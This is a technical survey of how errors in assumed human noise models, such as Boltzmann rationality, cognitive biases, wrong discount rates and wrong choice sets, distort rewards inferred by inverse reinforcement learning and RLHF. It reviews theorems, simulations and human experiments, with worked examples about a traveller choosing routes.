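Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous noise model, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They call a noise model g a δ-perturbation of a noise model f if the two always give policies within δ of each other. They show that f is ε-robust to all such perturbations (among those that satisfy the third condition) exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f. No continuous noise model separates rewards in this way, for any δ above 0 and any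 ε below 1, so none is robust in this sense.

The traveller example shows why. The logit model with β = 1 predicts that he takes the safe route 50.25 per cent of the time if w is 2.01, and 49.75 per cent if w is 1.99. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite order, so they are as far apart as possible, but an error of half a percentage point in the predicted frequency is enough to mistake one for the other. If both values of w were closer to 2, a smaller error would be enough.

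Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying, since few demonstrators care so little about everything. They show that requiring the reward to have some minimum size does not rule out such demonstrators if size means the raw numbers. Potential shaping can make those numbers as large as one likes without affecting behaviour, so a demonstrator who is almost indifferent can still have a reward function with large values.

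The inference becomes more robust if the analyst can assume a minimum strength of preference. Suppose she knows that one route is better for him by at least 1 minute, but not which one. Under her model he must take the safe route either at least 73 per cent of the time or at most 27 per cent, so mistaking one case for the other would take an error of at least 46 percentage points. More generally, a Boltzmann model regains some robustness if the reward has both a minimum and a maximum size after the analyst has removed shaping and redistribution. She needs the maximum because people with very large rewards hardly ever err, so she can learn little from their behaviour about how they rank the options they reject.

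A distance of 1 also overstates the harm in the near-indifferent case. If w is 2.01 and the app sends the traveller by the fast route, he loses a hundredth of a minute. The STARC distance divides out the size of the reward, so it is the same for this error as for a reversal that loses him an hour.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

The result about discounting is harder to dismiss because it also applies to people who care a great deal. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of human discount rates vary considerably, so an analyst will rarely know the right value. They prove that a noise model unaffected by potential shaping, as all three standard models are, is not ε-robust to any error in the discount rate γ for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment except those where actions don't affect what happens next.

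The proof uses the fact that shaping terms cancel and so don't affect behaviour. If the woman who walks home discounts at 0.9, we can change any reward by adding 0.9x for entering the park and subtracting x for leaving it one step later. The later penalty is worth 0.9x when she enters, so the two changes cancel and her choices stay the same. If she discounts at 0.89, the penalty is worth only 0.89x, so the park route gains 0.01x. This is a gain of 10 when x is 1,000 and a loss of 10 when x is −1,000. The two changed rewards therefore produce the same behaviour at 0.9 but can rank the routes in opposite order at 0.89.

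Now suppose she discounts at 0.89 and the analyst assumes 0.9. The analyst must choose a discount rate to compare rewards, and it has to differ from at least one of these two.

If the comparison rate differs from the rate in the analyst's model, the model cannot distinguish between certain rewards that are opposites at the comparison rate, which breaks the second condition. If it differs from the walker's rate, two opposite rewards would make the walker behave identically. Whatever reward the analyst infers from that behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two. Since almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, she has no better guarantee than if she had picked a reward at random.

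The same argument works for a wrong transition model, with redistribution over next states replacing shaping. In the park gate example, an adjustment made no difference while the gate was open nine evenings in ten, but it made the park worse once the council shut the gate every other evening.

These results extend beyond the standard models. Skalse and Abate prove that if a quantity is not robust to some error, nothing computed from it is robust to the corresponding error. The optimal action values Q are not robust to a wrong transition model, so no noise model that computes choice probabilities from them is robust to it either, including models with lapses or probit errors.

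### Restricting the possible rewards

The walker's example needed a very large x. With discount rates only 0.01 apart, a spurious gain of 10 required a bonus of 900 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. If the analyst can rule out any x above 10, the spurious gain is at most 0.1, which could still reverse a close choice but not every choice.

Skalse and Abate define robustness relative to a set of possible rewards. They note that their results on discounting and transitions depend on pairs of rewards that a smaller set might exclude. A short list of features can exclude such pairs, provided that no weighted combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. But the set must also contain the true reward, or the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

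The restriction on rewards can be probabilistic. Suppose a set contains the true reward with probability 95 per cent, the model is ε-robust to g on that set, and the learning algorithm picks a reward from the set whenever one fits the data. The inferred reward is then within ε of the truth with probability at least 95 per cent. A prior over rewards can therefore provide robustness that the noise model lacks, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

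### A small model error that ruins the estimate

In a different setup, Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a vector of parameters θ, such as the traveller's w, and assume that one value θ\* fits best under the true noise model. The analyst chooses the value θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable under her own model, and her error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².

They measure the error in the noise model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state, this is

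D(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σ π\*(a) ln(π\*(a) / π̃(a)), with the sum over all actions a

where π\* gives the demonstrator's true action probabilities and π̃ gives the ones the analyst assumes. It is zero if the two agree, and it grows as the demonstrator more often takes actions that the assumed model makes unlikely.

Their Theorem 2 is a negative result for any decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. It states that for every ε above 0, there is a demonstrator whose policy is within ε of the assumed one in every state and under every reward, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one. The squared error in θ is nevertheless claimed to exceed half the largest squared distance between any two values of θ. That factor of one half is slightly too strong. If θ is a single number and the estimate falls in the middle of its range, the true value is at most half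 the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the squared range. The error is still as large as possible, up to a constant factor.

Their example is a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). High numbers are better when θ is near 1, and low numbers are better when θ is near 0. The analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and records one choice, say 0.99, so she infers that θ is near 1. The real demonstrator follows the same model, except that if his θ is below 0.001, his probability density in a tiny interval around 0.99 is about a billion times higher than the model predicts. The recorded choice therefore fits best with θ near 0.

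The quirk hardly affects the KL divergence because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow. If its width is 10⁻¹⁵, the divergence is about 0.00001, but the demonstrator chooses a number in the interval less than one time in a million. The recorded choice is the most likely one only in the sense that the density peaks there, and nearly every other choice he could make would lead the analyst to a different estimate.

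Hong and colleagues therefore call the construction adversarial. It places the demonstrator's bias on exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record. The term is fair because the theorem shows that a bad demonstrator exists for each data set, but does not show that any one demonstrator usually produces bad data. The construction fails when there are only a few discrete actions, because a large increase in the probability of a common action also produces a large divergence.

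### A bound on the average error

Theorem 3 is the good news:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the squared error in the reward parameters, averaged over the data sets that the demonstrator might produce. The divergence on the right compares the two policies only at the true reward. It is averaged over states, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits them, with later visits discounted. An error in the noise model therefore adds nothing to the divergence if it concerns only states the demonstrator never reaches.

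The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. The log-probability of each action in each state, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. The likelihood then has one peak, and c sets at least how sharp it is.

The bound has a short proof when data is plentiful. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the analyst's model assigns to the demonstrator's choices. Her estimate θ̃ maximises L, so by the curvature assumption L(θ̃) exceeds L(θ\*) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². No model can assign the choices a higher average log-probability than the demonstrator's own probabilities do, and the KL divergence is the amount by which L(θ\*) is below that maximum. So L(θ̃) exceeds L(θ\*) by at most the divergence, and combining the two inequalities gives the theorem.

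This argument needs strong log-concavity only for the assumed model. Hong and colleagues also assume it for the demonstrator, but many plausible demonstrators don't have it. If the traveller takes the safe route from habit on 70 per cent of journeys, the probability of that route levels off at 0.7 as w falls, and its logarithm is no longer concave. The same happens, at lower values of w, if he has occasional lapses.

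The size of c is a bigger practical problem. For the logit model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the safe route, so it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the analyst knows that w is between 0 and 4, c is 0.105 and the factor 2/c is 19, but the factor rises to about 810 if she knows only that w is between 0 and 8.

The strong-habit model gave w = 1.31 and the logit model gave 3.39, so if the strong-habit model is correct, the logit estimate has a squared error of 4.3. The divergence between the two models at the true reward is 0.46, and with w between 0 and 4 the bound is 8.8. The error is then within the bound, but the target conclusion that w exceeds 2 is false. The bound would guarantee that conclusion only if the divergence were below 0.10. The analyst would need evidence other than the traveller's choices to know this, because the divergence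 depends on the traveller's true reward.

### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this work. They say that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

The first objection is the most serious, and it explains the apparent contradiction over discounting. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on the divergence that is proportional to the error in the discount rate, while Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error can be disastrous. Both can be true because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. If θ can vary in a way that amounts to shaping, the likelihood is flat in that direction, c is zero, and the bound becomes infinite. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that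 uniqueness is a rather strong assumption, but they set the ambiguity aside as a separate issue, even though it is the main source of the problem for discount rates.

Even where their bound applies, it can be too loose to use. It is

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and true discount rates. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to 3.6, about eight times the divergence of the strong-habit model.

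Whether the objection to squared distance holds depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. If she can rescale the whole reward freely, squared distance is close to meaningless. But the traveller's weight on minutes is fixed at −1, so an error of 0.5 in w means half a minute per unit of risk. Someone who wants to know whether w exceeds 3 learns more from a bound on that error than from a STARC distance, which in this example depends only on which route the traveller prefers. Hong and colleagues give another reason to compare parameters directly: the analyst often doesn't know where she will use the reward, and some environments will magnify any small disagreement.

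Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to their own log-concavity assumption. The assumption fails if an action can become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. In a three-by-three grid, they place rewards so that going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Planning problems easily produce this pattern because the same first step can lead to two different goals. Observing someone go up would then give the likelihood two separate peaks, and a small error in the noise model could determine which is higher. Hong and colleagues argue that many natural biases do not cause this problem, and support the claim with simulations and human data.

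Similar disagreements exist in Bayesian statistics. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues, who found that two similar models can lead to completely opposite conclusions, and Sprungk, who found that inference is stable under a different measure of distance between models. An analyst who reads that reward inference is "robust" or "fragile" should therefore check which rewards the theorem allows and how it measures both kinds of error.

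### Learning the noise model from the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an analyst cannot avoid the risk of a wrong noise model by inferring the noise model and the reward together and preferring the simplest pair that fits. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that a preference for joint simplicity always admits degenerate solutions.

A noise model and a reward can be treated as two parts of a computer program that outputs the demonstrator's policy, with simplicity measured by the program's length. The correct pair produces the policy, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does. Another pair is almost as short as that program. Its noise model contains the program and ignores the reward, and its reward is zero everywhere, which implies that the demonstrator wants nothing.

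Reversing the signs of both the reward and β gives another degenerate pair, which takes only a few extra symbols to describe. This is the hypothesis that people act to get as little of what they want as possible. A preference for simplicity may exclude some elaborate explanations, but it can't separate these pairs from the correct one. Observing more behaviour doesn't help either, because all the pairs, including the correct one, predict the same policy.

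The analyst therefore needs to learn about people's errors from somewhere else. She might measure β on a task with a specified reward, as Ghosal and colleagues propose, or assume that people make the same kinds of error across several tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, tried the second approach and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

### Bounds over all nearby noise distributions

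An analyst who cannot learn the noise model can still ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn her conclusion. She can find the full range of w across all error distributions within a certain distance of the logit model, rather than trying only a few named alternatives.

For the traveller this takes one line of algebra. The logit model assumes that he takes the safe route whenever w − 2 + e is positive, where the error e follows a logistic distribution. Suppose that e can follow any distribution whose KL divergence from the logistic is at most δ, and that his long-run share of safe journeys is exactly 80 per cent. For a given w, let p be the share that the logistic distribution predicts. The distribution that raises or lowers this share to 0.8 with the least divergence makes all errors that lead to the safe route more or less likely by one common factor, and adjusts the rest by another.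 Its divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/p) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − p))

and w is possible if this is no more than δ.

With δ = 0 the only possible value is 3.39. With δ = 0.01 the range is 3.04 to 3.75, and with δ = 0.05 it is 2.65 to 4.25. The range first reaches 2 when δ is 0.19, so the conclusion that he values the safe route above the fast one holds for every error distribution less than 0.19 from the logistic. A 60 per cent habit is exactly at this limit. Theorem 3 could guarantee the conclusion only up to 0.10, because its formula also has to cover less favourable cases.

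The calculation also shows that w can fall to 2 only if the errors favour the safe route, meaning that he would choose it more than half the time even if the two routes were equally good. If the analyst requires the errors to favour neither route, w stays above 2 however large δ is, for the same reason that the first four noise models agreed.

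## Simulated demonstrators whose true reward is known

The last section gave bounds on how wrong an inferred reward could be. In simulations, researchers can measure the actual error that a particular mistake in the noise model causes, because they program the demonstrator and so know its true reward.

### How such a study works

The researcher picks a reward and programs a simulated demonstrator to pursue it with a known bias. She then uses a different noise model to infer the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour, and compares the result with the reward she picked.

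We can do this by hand for the traveller who chooses between a fast route and a safe one. Let his true w be 1, so the fast route is better for him by 1 minute. Suppose he takes the safe route out of habit on 70 per cent of journeys and chooses by the logit model with β = 1 on the rest. He then takes the safe route 78 per cent of the time, so a typical record of ten journeys has eight safe ones. Suppose the analyst considers only w = 1 and w = 3, gives them equal prior probability, and assumes the logit model with β = 1 for every journey. Each safe journey then multiplies the odds on w = 3 by e, and each fast journey divides them by e. The ten journeys therefore give odds of e⁶, about 400 to 1, in favour of the wrong value.

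Log loss, a common measure of the error, is minus the natural logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. Before the analyst sees any journeys, her log loss is ln 2 = 0.69. After she sees ten, it is 6.0, so she would have done better to ignore the data. If she saw 100 journeys and 78 were safe, it would be 56.

If she had known the habit's exact strength, her log loss after ten journeys would have been 0.41. Assuming a 60 per cent habit would have given 0.62, still better than the prior. Assuming a 50 per cent habit would have given 0.96, worse than the prior but far better than 6.0.

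### Eight programmed biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, carried out this kind of study for eight biases. They started from the Bellman update, the rule by which a perfect planner works out the value V of a state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over next states s′

Each bias changes one part of the rule.

- Boltzmann noise softens the maximum over actions.
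- Illusion of control raises the transition probabilities to a power n and rescales them. With a large n, the demonstrator treats the likeliest outcome as certain.
- Optimism shifts probability towards good outcomes, and pessimism towards bad ones.
- Prospect bias compresses large gains and losses, and weights losses by a factor c.
- Extremal bias makes the demonstrator care about the best moment of an experience instead of the total.
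- Three kinds of short-sightedness complete the list: too low a discount rate, planning only h steps ahead, and hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for the near future and shallow for the far future.

Their main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had one of four reward levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They recorded 3, 15 or 30 moves at a time and computed the posterior exactly, so there was no approximation error. If the prior is uniform over the 64 candidates, a prediction that ignores the behaviour has a log loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

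When Chan and colleagues analysed the biased demonstrators with a Boltzmann model at β = 10, the inference could be worse than keeping the prior. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences in loss between biases when the model was right.

One of their examples shows how this happens. A demonstrator on a grid can walk to a nearby reward or a more distant one, but he plans at most four steps ahead, so he never considers the distant one. He walks to the nearby reward whatever the other is worth. The Boltzmann analyst assumes he weighed both and concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

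In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong parameter gave a much lower log loss than assuming Boltzmann rationality. An analyst who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, heavily discounting future rewards and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boltzmann model because β was fixed at 10 rather than fitted to the demonstrator. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so some lower β would always have done at least as well as the prior.

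### When a bias helps

Chan and colleagues also gave the analyst the exact model of each bias and found that biased demonstrators can reveal more about their reward than perfect planners do. With 30 moves, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting with a lower log loss than a perfect planner, and moderate optimism gave the best result.

In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned less far ahead revealed more about their reward. A car merges into a lane between two slower cars, and the analyst has to infer which of four equally likely weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. The prior has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the analyst learned almost nothing, and the log loss was 1.383. It fell to 0.824 with a horizon of five steps and to 0.690 with three, because these drivers left the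 road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise.

These results show that a bias can help, but not that it usually does. In the random problems, Chan and colleagues compared the perfect planner with the best setting of each bias, which they picked after seeing the results. They acknowledge that the benefit also requires a precise model of the bias. The losses under the wrong model are more relevant to an analyst who doesn't have such a model.

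### Setting β too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much an analyst gains by fitting β. Their demonstrators moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the reward weighted each of four colours. They compared three analysts: one who assumed β = 1, one who fitted β to behaviour under four known rewards, and one who knew the demonstrator's true noise model. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means planning with the inferred reward does as well as planning with the true one, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

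With Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, and regret was close to that of the analyst who knew the truth. Assuming β = 1 did much more harm when the true β was below 1 than when it was above 1.

Part of their explanation is a proposition that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β the analyst assumes. The proposition is too strong, and its proof does not account for the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. For example, if the traveller's true w is 3 and he always takes the safe route, the logit model makes his record more probable under w = 4, and more probable still under w = 40.

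A weaker argument is enough to explain the asymmetry. Under the true reward, an optimal choice among k options has a probability of at least 1/k at any β, so it can never count very heavily against that reward. But a mistake that lowers the demonstrator's reward by L has a probability of at most exp(−βL) under the true reward. For L = 2, this bound is 0.14 at β = 1 and two in a billion at β = 10. An analyst who sets β too high will therefore reject the true reward after a few mistakes.

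Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the side of a low β. That is sound advice for using the reward to choose actions, but a low β increased the squared error in the reward weights even where regret stayed low. They say this is because adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely cause is that they averaged over a posterior of unit-length reward vectors. A low β spreads out the posterior, which shortens the average vector, and a shorter vector pointing the same way gives the same plan.

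Whether the error matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Assuming too low a β doesn't change which route the traveller seems to prefer, but it can make his w seem to be above 4 when it isn't.

### How far a fitted β can stand in for a bias

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their demonstrators three of the biases above: a low discount rate, extremal bias, and optimism or pessimism. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two but not for optimism. When they combined the first two in one demonstrator, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the true model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the fitted model was clearly better than the default, but the difference between the fitted and true models could be noise.

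The β that best fitted an optimistic demonstrator varied considerably between rewards, so a value measured under the known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. At the extremes of optimism and pessimism, no Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well under any reward. An analyst could detect the first problem by fitting β separately under several known rewards, and the second by checking how well the model predicts the behaviour.

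She would get no such warning from an extremely short-sighted demonstrator. At a discount rate of 0.1, β was nearly the same for every reward and the Boltzmann model fitted almost perfectly, but the reward inferred with it was worse than the one inferred with the true model. Many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues point out that a bias need not affect every kind of behaviour. False beliefs about where actions lead will distort a demonstration, because the demonstrator has to plan it, but not a comparison between two completed journeys. An analyst who suspects false beliefs can therefore infer the reward separately from demonstrations and from comparisons, and see whether the target conclusion changes.

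### Reward error as the bias grows

Chan and colleagues mostly compared a correct model with a wrong one. Hong and colleagues increased the bias gradually from zero to see whether a small error in the noise model could cause a sudden large error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues used three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. The demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, but if it fell into lava on the way, it could reach neither. On 30 per cent of moves, it slipped in a direction it had not chosen. The analyst knew everything except the value of the goal, θ, and had to pick it from 64 values between 1 and 4. The analyst also had the equivalent of unlimited data, because the researchers calculated exactly how often the demonstrator would visit each square.

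One group of demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal too readily. An analyst who assumes they know the risk would mistake this for a higher θ. Another group discounted the future too heavily and stopped at the waypoint, which looks like a lower θ. For both biases, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies, and small divergences went with small errors.

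The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. The same misjudgement of the slipping risk caused a larger reward error in one gridworld than in the other two, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more there. So an analyst should judge how much a false belief matters by how much it changes the predicted behaviour in her own setting.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position, which had 32 candidate values, and each data set had 10,000 observations. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways. Others were copies of a learning program stopped partway through training, and these made errors that no simple change to the Bellman update would produce.

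The curves show no sudden jump, which is good evidence against the worst-case construction from the last section, at least for these biases. The agreement with the team's theorems is weaker evidence, because their bound for false beliefs is as loose as the one for discount rates. If the demonstrator thinks the slipping risk is 20 per cent instead of 30, the bound on the divergence is 15,000, far more than any two policies in those gridworlds could reach. The curves also flatten partly because the true θ is 3 and the candidates lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error can never exceed 4.

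The reward in each of these tasks also depended on a single unknown number. That leaves little room for different rewards to explain the same behaviour, the ambiguity that caused the most damaging results on discount rates.

### Options the demonstrator never had

A noise model gives the probability that a person chooses each option in a set, but the analyst may be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

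In the simulations, a demonstrator crossed a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava, choosing the best path from a limited set. The analyst inferred the demonstrator's reward while assuming a different set of paths. The table gives the regret, which is the return lost by acting on this inferred reward instead of the one the analyst would have inferred with the correct set. A negative value means the mistake happened to help. Each row covers 24 randomly generated pairs of sets.

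| Error in the assumed set | Could the demonstrator choose the best path? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real options missing | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| False options added | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| False options added | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Both | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors made no difference to the resulting plan. The mean in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. The last two means are less than two standard errors above zero because there were few cases and they varied widely.

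The inferred reward is badly wrong in these cases because the analyst is mistaken about which paths the demonstrator could take. Suppose he can choose only between two long paths through lava, and he takes the slightly less bad one. If the analyst's set contains that path and otherwise only shorter ones with less lava, he seems to have picked the worst option. She infers that he likes long walks through lava, when in fact he dislikes them.

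The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if every such pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the demonstrator would choose the same path from either set. That is reassuring about the average effect of random mistakes, but an analyst probably errs in one direction, for example by assuming that people notice more options than they do.

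Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since this makes the disastrous case less likely, though it doesn't rule out serious errors. In another test, they let the demonstrator consider only paths that ended at the goal, reasoning that people take "goal" to mean "end". The analyst's larger set included a path that avoided the lava altogether, and she wrongly inferred that the demonstrator had rejected it. The regret was 0.67.

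If the analyst is wrong about the traveller's options, the resulting record can look exactly like a habit. Suppose the fast route is closed on 70 per cent of days and the analyst doesn't know it. The record will be the same as if the traveller took the safe route from habit on 70 per cent of days. Both explanations give the same w, so a perturbation test that includes the habit already covers the closures.

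### Demonstrators who are still learning

The partly trained pilots in Lunar Lander made mistakes because they were beginners, but each kept the same policy throughout, whereas a real beginner improves while the analyst watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who improve in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, using proofs and no simulations.

The first assumption is only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. An analyst can then predict the best action well by guessing the learner's latest action, but she can't in general learn anything about how the learner ranks the other actions. For example, a traveller who always takes the safe route satisfies the assumption whether he slightly prefers it or can't stand the alternative.

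The second kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to his current estimate of the reward, which converges to the true reward. The analyst can treat the overall frequencies of his actions as if they came from a fixed Boltzmann policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the analyst's average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, if she knows β and no action becomes vanishingly rare. The error bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer, so it is weak for demonstrators who seldom err.

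The inferred w can take many journeys to converge on the true value. Suppose the traveller's true w is 3, but he believes it is 1 for his first 50 journeys. Under the logit model with β = 1, his expected safe share over 100 journeys is 50 per cent, which gives an inferred w of 2. After 1,000 journeys, the inferred w is 2.89. Refitting without the first 50 journeys is a simple perturbation test for this problem, and it would give about 3 in both cases.

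### A true preference missing from the list

In most of these simulations, the true reward was among the candidates. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) make the same assumption about financial risk in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they infer how a client judges risk from a series of choices between two portfolios. Each candidate is a distortion riskmetric, a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one number by giving different weights to good and bad outcomes. In their sample question, portfolio A has a 10 per cent chance of losing 9 units or more and could lose 13 at worst. Portfolio B has a 10 per cent chance of losing 9.5 or more and could lose 10 at worst. A client who judges by the 10 per cent figure picks A, while one who looks only at the worst case picks B.

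Liu and colleagues start with equal probabilities on a finite list of candidate riskmetrics and allow for clients who sometimes answer against their own preference. They prove that, under mild conditions, the method converges on the client's riskmetric roughly exponentially fast in the number of questions. They justify the finite list by arguing that different riskmetrics can rank the available options identically and that financial advisers already sort clients into a few risk profiles.

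The guarantee applies only to clients whose true preference is on the list. If that preference is missing, the posterior will usually still approach probability 1 on one of the candidates, because it depends only on how the candidates compare with each other. Suppose the traveller's true w is 1.8 and he follows the logit model with β = 1, but the analyst considers only a careless type with w = 0 and a cautious type with w = 3. He takes the safe route on about 45 of 100 journeys. The odds are then about 13 million to 1 in favour of the cautious type, so the analyst is almost certain that w exceeds 2, when it is actually 1.8.

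Asking more questions would only make her more certain. She could find the error by comparing the winning candidate's prediction of 73 safe journeys in 100 with the 45 in the record.

### Biases that nobody programmed

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because experimenters can't choose which biases a person has. But a simulated demonstrator has only the biases its programmers thought of.

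Under all eight biases, the demonstrator still plans in pursuit of the reward, though he plans badly or misjudges its size. None of the biases is a habit that ignores the reward, like the one that reversed the conclusion about the traveller. The simulations also do not show how common any bias is. Freedman and colleagues say that their randomly drawn choice sets are not realistic, so the share of harmful cases in their table cannot be used to estimate the share among real shoppers or drivers.

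The studies are not fully independent. Anca Dragan co-authored all four that ran the simulations described here, and Ghosal and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both model biases as changes to the Bellman update, an approach they took from Chan and colleagues. Most of the studies could therefore have missed a bias that doesn't fit this approach.

Researchers have to study people to find biases that nobody has thought of, but they can know a person's reward only to the extent that they set it themselves.

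## Experiments with people whose reward is set in advance

An experimenter can set a person's reward by telling her what earns points in a game. The analyst then infers a reward from how she plays and compares it with the rules. The correct reward is known, as it is with a simulated demonstrator, but her play contains real human mistakes instead of simulated ones.

The design only works if the participant wants the points. If she would rather finish early, the analyst will mistake the difference between her actual reward and the assigned one for a fault in the noise model.

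### Ten pilots and one clone

Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander with simplified controls. Members of their own laboratory and department provided demonstrations, so the players were not a cross-section of the public. The analyst again had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed they were skilled would probably place the pad too close to the start.

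The team pooled the players' flights instead of inferring a reward from each player's, and trained one policy to imitate them (behaviour cloning). This policy served as the demonstrator. They then gave the analyst a series of noise models in which the demonstrator acts like the clone with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies fell, and so did the error in the inferred position. In these tests, small errors in the noise model never led to large errors in the inferred reward.

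The divergence had to fall, because mixing the true policy into a model can only reduce it as the true policy's share, α, grows. It is never more than −ln α, or 0.69 at α = 0.5. The fall in reward error is a real finding, but it covers only mixtures of the near-optimal pilot model and the true policy. Improving a noise model by adding a term for misjudged gravity would not produce such a mixture, and might increase the reward error by removing one error that had been cancelling another.

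Pooling also hides differences between people. If one traveller always takes the safe route and another always takes the fast one, their pooled record is evenly split, and the logit model infers w = 2 even though both are far from indifferent. Cloning removes more detail because the clone chooses from the current state alone, so it can't reproduce a pilot who improves with practice or repeats what she did on her last flight.

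### Summed reward or regret

Instead of watching people act, an analyst can show them two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which they prefer. Developers train language models on such comparisons, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The noise model then has to link the reward to a comparison. Most researchers assume that people tend to prefer the segment that collects more reward:

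P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look at how good the decisions were:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

regret(σ) = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)), summed over the steps of σ

V\* and Q\* are the state and action values under an optimal policy, so a segment's regret is the return lost through its suboptimal actions.

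Suppose a walker is 5 minutes from home and each minute of walking has a reward of −1. One segment shows her walking 2 minutes towards home and another shows her walking 2 minutes away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4. In the second, she has walked 2 minutes and is now 7 minutes from home, so she will walk at least 9 minutes in total instead of 5. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first segment.

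To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. In the instructions, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, coins added $1, and roadblocks subtracted $1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The team discarded data from participants who did badly on comprehension questions or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

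The regret model predicted held-out answers better, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. (Log loss here scores the probability the model gave to the actual answer, not to the true reward.) Neither model fits closely, partly because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either one. More direct evidence is that, among pairs whose summed rewards differed by a fixed amount, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

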